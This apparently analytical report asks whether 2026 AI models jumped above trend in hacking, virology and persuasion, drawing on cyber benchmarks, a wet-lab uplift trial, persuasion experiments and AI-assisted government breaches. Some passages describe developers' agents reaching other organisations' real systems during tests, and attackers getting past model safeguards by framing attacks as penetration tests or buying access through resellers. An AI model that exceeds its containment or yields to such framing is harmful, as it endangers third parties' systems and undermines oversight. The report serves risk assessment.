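Test saturation, when models score near the maximum, is the easiest possible explanation to check. It usually makes a jump look smaller, as it did for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it can also exaggerate one. If scores on older tests level off while models keep improving, the trend line ends up too low, and the next model to take a harder test appears to jump. This could account for part of the seven months. It can't account for the results on The Last Ones or Zero Energy, because in each case the testers used the same range for the models that failed and the models that succeeded.

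A threshold effect explains more of the abruptness, because success rates, like win rates in chess, change fastest in the middle of their range. The effect is easier to measure using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's odds on a test triple every two months, its success rate rises from 10% to 90% in eight months. The underlying skill improves steadily throughout, but someone who saw only the first and last results would think it had jumped.

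Irregular's results fit this picture fairly well. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the odds of success rose about 3.5 times on FrontierCyber and 3.9 times on CyScenarioBench. The increase on Zero Energy must have been far greater. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven runs in a row, which a model with a success rate below 76% would do less than 5% of the time, so its true rate was probably at least 76%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was as high as 10%, a rise to 76% would increase the odds nearly thirtyfold.

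The difference probably comes from the design of the tests. FrontierCyber averages over 226 varied challenges, and a new model solves some but not others, so the average changes gradually. Zero Energy is a single network that a model attacks repeatedly. An agent that can overcome its hardest obstacle will usually do so every time, and one that can't will fail every time. Zhao described the same pattern in METR's data. The Zero Energy results show that the September model could overcome some obstacle that the July model couldn't, but they are a poor guide to how much the underlying skill improved.

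Results on The Last Ones support the same interpretation on a smaller scale. Opus 4.6 completed none of its runs and the early Mythos Preview completed three in ten, but the average number of completed steps rose only from 16 to 22.

Hacking skill itself must have improved faster than before, either once or continuously, because the Cyber-ECI and AISI's time horizons also rose above their old trends. Saturation and thresholds don't explain those rises, since both measures are designed to stay smooth when a model crosses the threshold of a single test. If the improvement was a one-time jump, the best models would stay a constant distance ahead of the old trend, whereas a steeper trend would make that distance grow.

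A one-time jump and a lasting speedup are hard to tell apart over a few months. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend. If hacking skill began to improve 50% faster at that point, the leading model would be 9.5 months ahead when GPT-6 Astra came out five months later. If the rate had doubled, it would be twelve months ahead. Both figures lie inside Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview alone, so even a Cyber-ECI score for GPT-6 Astra might not show which happened.

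The indirect evidence favours a steeper trend over a single jump in April. After AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time, two models from different companies did better than the new estimate predicted, and two more then solved a range that AISI had expected to remain unsolved into 2027. On CyScenarioBench, the best published score rose from 29% for Mythos Preview in April to 37% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model, in June, and to 59% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Gains would have slowed after a single jump. AISI says there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down.

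One weakness of this evidence is that every test after June compares just a handful of models, and the two Astra models share a developer and presumably much of their training. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored slightly lower on CyScenarioBench than Mythos Preview had in April. Based on results up to July, the one-off break would have looked like the better explanation. AISI intends to run models from other companies on Zero Energy, which should show whether the gain is limited to one developer or shared across the field.

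The tests are also becoming too easy faster than their makers can replace them. In June, Epoch AI counted ExploitBench among the new tests that could still separate the best models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI warns that models may overtake its new ranges before it finishes building them, as Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports. When two models succeed every time, they differ only in time and cost. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model needed 64% less time and 61% less money for the same attack.

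## What experiments show in biology and persuasion

AISI can test a new model on a simulated network in a few days, so it can compare models released only weeks apart. The best evidence on biology and persuasion comes from experiments on people. These take months, and researchers rarely repeat them. Both fields have produced striking results since 2025, but researchers need several measurements of the same thing to establish a trend or a jump above it.

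### Written tests in virology

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used test of practical biological knowledge. Its 322 questions ask why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Three dozen leading experts, each answering a portion of the questions, averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

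AI models passed that level in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the test's first published results, and METR (2026) notes that it did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

The scoring makes these gaps look larger than they are. For each question, a person or model has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and a partly correct answer earns nothing. If each question had five statements and errors were independent, a test-taker who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 22%, one who judged 85% correctly would score 44%, and one who judged 90% correctly would score 59%.

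A model's high scores do not show that an amateur could use it well. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, all written or done on a computer. Some novices could use several leading models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

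*Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post, points out that the multiple represents a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Novices with AI therefore still got most answers wrong. Those rounded figures give an accuracy ratio of 3.4 and an odds ratio of 3.9, so the published number may be closer to an odds ratio.

Models alone often did better than novices using models. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% by itself. The novices evidently failed to get the best out of the models or to recognise good answers. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

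### A trial in a physical laboratory

All of this evidence is about answers to questions. Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested novices doing laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

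The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so poor results cannot be due to blocked requests.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

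Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

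Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that, for a typical task, the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes 1, which would mean no effect. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than an outcome chosen beforehand. The upper limit is the most useful part because it makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled novices' chances on such tasks.

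The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than its designers had expected. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but they also expected a large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey, which included 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

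At the low completion rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would have required between 600 and 700 participants, more than four times as many as took part. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the result as giving some confidence that there was no large effect, along with signs of a small one. According to METR, several experts lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

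The trial does not show what effect newer models would have. Participants used o3, Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and others of that generation, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 17 points, more than a year of progress at the usual rate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. It tested novices with four hours of training in how to use AI, so it shows little about people with some biology training, who can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

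### Why the written scores and the laboratory results differ

One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching someone do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

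A different explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined this by rereading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

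They concentrated on a task whose first step, choosing components, needed no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

The new figures change how much of the failure we can attribute to unskilled hands. Success on this task is a product of two rates:

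share who succeed = share with a workable plan × share of those who carry it out

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48% had a workable plan and 41% of those carried it out, so 20% succeeded. On the original count, the two figures would be 93% and 21%, which gives the same total but attributes nearly all the failures to carrying out the plan. If the models had given everyone a workable plan and 41% had still carried it out, about 25 people would have succeeded rather than 12. Even 25 is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful workers.

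So better advice could at most have doubled success on this task, and further improvement in the written part would have added nothing. The same limit applies to any attack with several requirements, so a score on a written test can jump while laboratory results barely change. Laboratory results could also improve without any change in scores on written questions if a model got better at coaching people through manual work, for instance by examining their photographs. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

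Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is plausible, especially since this task was the only one the internet group completed more often than the AI group. But checking whether a newer model gives the right advice is a written test, and in 2025 written tests led most experts to expect a much larger effect than the trial found.

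Researchers also disagree about how much a lack of laboratory skill protects against biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI, far more than the trial's designers had expected.

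A low success rate per person is also less reassuring when many people try. At the internet group's rate of 6.6%, there is about an even chance that at least one of ten such novices completes the core tasks. However, these novices had a working laboratory, a stock of materials, eight weeks and a project already divided into steps. An amateur working alone would start with none of those.

### Tools that design genomes and proteins

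The AI that matters in biology includes chatbots and *biological design tools*, which are specialised models that learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. These tools mostly help people who already have a laboratory and the training to use it.

In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute shared the first complete working genomes that generative AI had helped to write. They chose viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that 16 of the 285 designs they made and tested worked (5.6%). Some reproduced faster than the natural virus they were based on. One contained a protein from a more distant relative, a change that human engineers had tried before without success. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

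The result is impressive, but the case was unusually easy. The natural virus, ΦX174, has a genome of 5,386 letters that encodes 11 proteins. The genome of the bacterium it infects is about 850 times longer. Biologists have studied it for decades. In 1977 its DNA genome was the first anyone had read in full, and in 2003 a team built it from synthetic pieces. The designers also trained their models further on thousands of its relatives, which nobody could do for a virus with few known relatives.

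*Собрать и объяснить* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) describes two more 2026 studies that used the same virus. One measured the effect of every possible single substitution in the genome and compared the results with the forecasts of the best prediction programs. The other tested how well the model that generates genomes can forecast the effects of mutations. Both are relevant to an important limit of the original work, in which 94% of the designs failed and only experiments could show which ones. A model that could reliably predict its own failures would greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, which would matter more for misuse than a somewhat higher success rate.

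Design tools can also weaken a defence. Companies that make DNA to order use computer programs to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that these programs often missed them. The team worked only on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would still do harm. After developers updated the programs, they caught on average about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

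The tools lowered the danger threshold until the update raised it again. Neither change would have appeared in any model's test scores. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a November 2026 list of stories from Homeland Security Newswire.

Design tools may be the most likely source of a sudden jump confined to biology. Progress in general AI depends on huge amounts of computing power, but Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model with good biological data can design new viruses of this kind. Such a model would not appear on a general index like the ECI, so a sudden advance in design could leave the ECI on trend.

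### Whether biology has a trend to break

The best published scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test, were 43.8% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, so the odds of a correct answer doubled in about a year. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, the odds of success rose nearly fourfold between models released in July and September 2026. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the virology scores show no rise as abrupt.

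Two scores also can't reveal a jump, because any two points lie on a line. At least three are needed to show a departure from a steady trend. In the test's first published results, a model already outscored nearly all the experts, so if models made a sudden leap past human virologists, it happened before anyone was using this test to track them.

Studies of what people can do with AI are even harder to compare. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI compared GPT-4 with internet access alone in a study of 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in the accuracy of their answers. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without AI. Both studies judged written work, as Zhang and colleagues later did with different tasks and participants. Part of the apparently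 rapid progress from "no significant effect" to "four times as accurate" comes from differences in what the studies tested.

Only one sizeable trial covers physical laboratory work, and nobody appears to have published a similar one using 2026 models. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about every six months. The existing trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies launched four leading models while it was running, so even regular trials would lag behind the newest models.

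Repeating the trial at the same size could still be informative. If AI raised completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points, which METR gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy, the repeat would detect the increase roughly four times out of five. It would usually miss a doubling from 6% to 12%. The design is therefore reasonably good at detecting jumps but poor at detecting gradual growth, and the trial has to be run more than once to detect either.

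In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes it as 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than exam questions are, and testers can repeat them on every new model, but they don't measure whether a person can do the experiment.

### What makes AI persuasive

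Persuasion is easier to test because an experimenter needs only a chat window and volunteers. Experimenters usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. An effect of 10 points means that people moved, on average, 10 points further towards the position they heard defended than a control group who chatted about something neutral.

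AISI researchers and their collaborators ran the largest such experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a 51% gain would turn a 10-point effect into one of about 15 points.

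Both methods helped more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Hacking ability seems to rise largely as a by-product of general progress, but a sudden gain in persuasion would more likely come from a developer who trained for it. That gain could appear between one version of a model and the next, without a new generation of computing.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

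### AI against debaters and canvassers

Until recently, nobody knew whether AI could beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, strangers discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

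The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected" members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a three-week tournament.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
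| Selected members of the public (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to different groups of humans. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

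The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote more and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

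False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond survey answers, but people gave up very little by donating part of a £1 bonus they had just received.

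### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers asked the same people again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered, a median of ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

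AI's lead shrinks to 1.5 points. Two measurements are not enough to tell whether the effect faded steadily or mostly in the first few weeks. This matters for elections because a campaign could hold its conversations in the final days, when the effect would be closer to 13 points than to 2.

### From one conversation to mass influence

The 13-point effect applies to people who complete the conversation. If a campaign got one voter in a hundred to do so, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.13 points, falling to 0.02 by the follow-up. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would raise the initial shift to 0.26 points, while reaching ten times as many voters would raise it to 1.3.

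Hackenburg and colleagues likewise expect exposure to matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them. They also note that such long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey like theirs, where participants earned about £12 an hour.

AI does remove almost all of the labour cost of reaching people. A million 14-minute conversations take about 233,000 hours of a persuader's time, which costs £2.8 million at £12 an hour or £33 million at the £140 an hour the canvassers received. AI doesn't reduce the cost of the listener's time, so a campaign that had to pay people £12 an hour to listen would still spend £2.8 million.

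These experiments provide little evidence about the danger Sotala described, in which a manipulator needs to influence only one well-placed person. They measured average shifts of opinion among strangers who had volunteered to talk and had no more than a pound at stake. They did not test whether AI could get an employee to hand over a password or an official to break a rule. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less, and an insider usually knows a good deal about their own job. But an AI that talks to the same person every day might have far more influence than a single conversation does. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

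### Whether persuasion has jumped

Published comparisons of AI and human persuasiveness don't show whether AI improved suddenly or steadily, because they only rank AI against people, and on different tasks. A 2023 review of earlier studies found AI no more persuasive than people on average, later work found it at least as persuasive as ordinary people, and in 2026 it beat champion debaters. A steadily improving model would produce the same order of results, passing ordinary people first and debaters later.

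Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments give better evidence of a trend because they compare six models on a single scale. The oldest, GPT-4o, came out in May 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The first two experiments took place around November 2025. The third took place around April 2026 and included at least one model that had not existed during the first two. The researchers found no meaningful differences between the three experiments, so persuasion did not jump over those five months even though a new generation of models came out. Five months is a short period, however.

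Gains may slow, at least from the method that has worked so far. The persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, and adding another 4 would take about 110 claims. In the AI's present style, that is nearly 6,000 words, which would take 24 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, compared with 14 minutes for the whole conversation.

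This limit would also apply to the extra training that produced gains of up to 51%, since that training seems to work by making models use more information. It would not apply to methods that persuade in other ways, such as through long acquaintance or a convincing voice. The experiments could not test either of these because they covered only single text conversations between strangers.

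## What happened outside the tests after the cyber advances of 2026

Hacking is the only one of the three domains where real-world events can already help test whether a jump in ability creates acute risk. The leading models' hacking scores rose above their trend in April 2026, and by the end of November the European Commission and the British and Canadian governments had all reported attacks involving AI. Most of what investigators have published points to simple weaknesses and cheap tools, even though the timing suggests that the jump led to the attacks.

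### More recorded flaws

The earliest visible effect was on the defenders' side. Epoch AI counted software flaws rated High or Critical, the two most serious grades, at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, because flaws often enter the public record some time after they are found.

That delay makes the April figure harder to interpret. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on 7 April, so they had about three weeks to find flaws and get them recorded before the month ended. Some of the April flaws may have come from earlier searches, by Anthropic itself or by people using older models.

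The count also depends on how hard people look:

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

In May the count was 3.62 times the baseline. The number of flaws found per dollar would have risen by only about 21% if spending had tripled, but by about 140% if spending had risen by half. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in usage credits and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, probably raised spending, but nobody can tell how much of the spike came from a better model without the organisations' spending figures. Even a constant number per dollar might indicate progress, because a searcher with fixed skill finds the easy flaws first and then pays more for each new one.

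Mozilla praised Mythos Preview highly, while the curl project got little out of it, partly because Firefox is far larger than curl and has more places where old flaws could remain. The curl result is closer to a controlled comparison because it shows what the new model could add after older tools had finished, but it covers only one, unusually clean project.

Palo Alto Networks made a stronger claim, that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) in under three weeks. That would be at least seventeen times as fast. But the company included OpenAI's models in the claim and did not compare the models with those of a year earlier, so the figure is a measure of what AI can now do for a tester and only weak evidence of a jump in April.

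### Outages and hurried repairs

A surge in recorded flaws gives software maintainers more to repair in the same time. The Paypers (2026) reports that unnamed "tech experts" blamed rapid patching for several failures, including a nationwide halt to US flights that lasted several hours, and outages affecting banking and Microsoft applications. The claim is plausible, since engineers who rush out a patch have less time to test it, but The Paypers cites no airline, bank or regulator to support it.

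The same article reports that in November a ransomware gang called n0n claimed to have caused outages at Visa and JPMorgan. Both companies blamed other causes and said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. The cause of an outage is hard to determine from a distance, because it could be an attack, a hasty patch or an ordinary fault, and a criminal gang has a reason to claim responsibility in every case. Until companies publish their own findings, outages are weak evidence that the rush to patch did harm.

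### The government attacks

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November. Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) reports that the EU had never before disclosed an attack that used an AI tool. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said that the attackers had used AI tools and that the Commission had temporarily taken down several applications but had no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. He did not say who was responsible or what the AI had done, so "AI tools" could mean anything from a program that looked for weak points to a system that ran the whole attack.

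Politico described a more serious attack, though Regnier declined to confirm its account. It reported that the disruption lasted at least ten days and affected systems for payslips, timesheets and medical reimbursements, and that the attack might have exposed large amounts of personal data. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that CERT-EU, which handles the digital security of EU institutions, found that the attackers had used ARTEX, an attack framework that anyone could download. CERT-EU had publicly warned about ARTEX on 4 November, before the Commission disclosed the attack, but Regnier did not name the tool.

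Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an incident on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack, which it described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details and that it continued to make payments. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cautions that his statement was not a completed forensic finding. The government has named neither the tools nor the attackers.

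Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November that someone had breached NEXCOL, the online system through which companies apply for export permits. It restored the service on 28 November. The government's chief information office said it had detected unauthorised activity on federal networks over several weeks and believed the attackers had used AI-enabled tools. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* quotes the office as saying that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were "well known" and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

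In all three cases, officials shut down at least some of the affected services themselves to contain the attack or repair the systems, so the length of an outage depends on the defenders' caution as well as the attackers' actions. The Canadian office also warned that more public websites might go offline while staff applied security patches. That warning is the best official evidence that repairs disrupt services, but it describes planned interruptions, not patches that went wrong.

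On 27 October, Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) said that successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled, but reports differ on the period. Trollheimsporten's *NSM hever det nasjonale cyberrisikonivået til høyt*, a local news report that closely follows the agency's press release, gives the past half-year, as does the headline of Euronews' *Norway says 'successful' cyberattacks have tripled in last six months* (2026). UDN's *挪威遭駭得逞次數一年增至3倍 當局示警AI助攻*, a Taiwanese report, quotes the agency's director as saying "the past year". The difference matters because the half-year began in late April, just after Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, while a full year includes months before the jump.

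The press release also gives the ratio without the underlying counts. If successful operations rose from two to six, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 14% of the time, assuming the incidents were independent and the true rate had not changed. For a rise from ten to thirty, the figure is about 0.1%.

Norway is the hardest case to explain for anyone who attributes the autumn's attacks to AI. The agency called AI-run operations a serious risk but said that nobody had documented one in the country. Attackers may have used AI without leaving traces, but the increase could also have had other causes. UDN notes that several European countries had already warned that Russia was intensifying its hybrid attacks, including cyberattacks, because of the war in Ukraine. Since successful attacks tripled in Norway without any known use of AI, an increase elsewhere is not by itself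 a sign that AI caused it.

Some of the most alarming claims have little support. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* reports that attackers who "apparently" used ARTEX stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA. The article gives no source for this and dates ARTEX's appearance to the summer of 2025, a year too early. In October, hackers disabled refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had done this with "a Chinese model" but offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it.

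AI developers' own agents also reached other organisations' real systems during tests in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats this mainly as a failure of containment.

### What ARTEX is and which models it uses

ARTEX is free penetration-testing software. Its operator sets a goal in plain language, and a group of AI agents plans the steps, carries them out and reports back. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á*, a Vietnamese report, says that a Chinese engineer published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then users had made more than 12,000 copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that the security company Infrawatch has since found more than 130 variants.

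Microsoft reported in November that state-backed and criminal groups were using ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for spying on American telephone companies, among them. In October another group, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, compromised the backup service of the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft says the group used ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. In one campaign, the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

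The number of attackers using ARTEX is harder to estimate. On 4 November, the security company Censys found 1,465 internet servers with an exposed ARTEX control panel, which it estimated were about 815 separate installations. It warned that some belonged to legitimate researchers. Only about a tenth of the roughly 1,500 installations that TechRadar mentions also ran another tool common in attacks. But counting exposed panels misses any attackers who hid theirs.

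ARTEX contains no AI model. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, it can work with leading commercial models, open-weight models and models with their safeguards removed. To tell whether the spring's jump played a part in an ARTEX attack, an investigator would therefore need to know which model the attacker connected.

The most specific evidence comes from an FBI advisory. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a partisan account that quotes the advisory at some length, says that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' own machines. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, which the FBI attributed to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents an attack as a penetration test.

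Bessent went further and said that all AI attacks come from Chinese models, but the attack on South Korean financial institutions contradicts him. In early October the security company CrowdStrike linked it to ARTEX running with Anthropic's Claude, Kiến Thức reports. The attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. Britain's NCSC says that attackers often combine such frameworks with open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A company's restrictions may therefore do little to stop an attacker who buys access through someone else's account.

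None of this identifies the model behind the attacks on the European Commission, the Department for Work and Pensions or NEXCOL, and officials have not named one.

### The case for the frontier jump

If the jump at the frontier caused the attacks, the attackers should have used the skill that jumped. Epoch AI found the clearest advance in building exploits for software flaws. According to the NCSC's guidance of 24 November, the frameworks relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and similar weaknesses, and did not exploit software flaws, whether new or known. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that many of these weaknesses come from technical debt, meaning years of postponed maintenance. IBTimes UK reports the NCSC's view that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. Attacks instead became faster, more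 persistent and cheaper.

Much of the spring's defensive work therefore did not address the autumn's attacks. Patching a flaw that Mythos Preview found does not stop an attacker from using a password that an employee left in a public file. An organisation could have repaired every flaw in the count of 21 organisations and still been vulnerable to ARTEX.

The NCSC's finding weakens the frontier explanation but doesn't rule it out, partly because investigators mostly study the attacks they notice. ARTEX is easy to notice. In one campaign by the group behind the ConnectWise attack, Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, up to 2,900 a minute. The NCSC says that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warns that later ones may not. An attacker with a stronger model and more patience would be less likely to be noticed, so the published evidence would over-represent crude, noisy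 attacks if better ones were also taking place.

Advances at the frontier can also reach cheaper models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a joint advisory in which three American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of systematically extracting capabilities from leading American models since late 2024. If the agencies are right, a cheap DeepSeek model gained some of its skill from frontier models through this distillation, though the advisory doesn't establish that its hacking skill came from the models whose hacking skill jumped in April. Such a transfer can be quick. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the open-weight model Kimi K3, announced in July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that no model had completed it before Mythos Preview.

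### The case for cheaper and older skills

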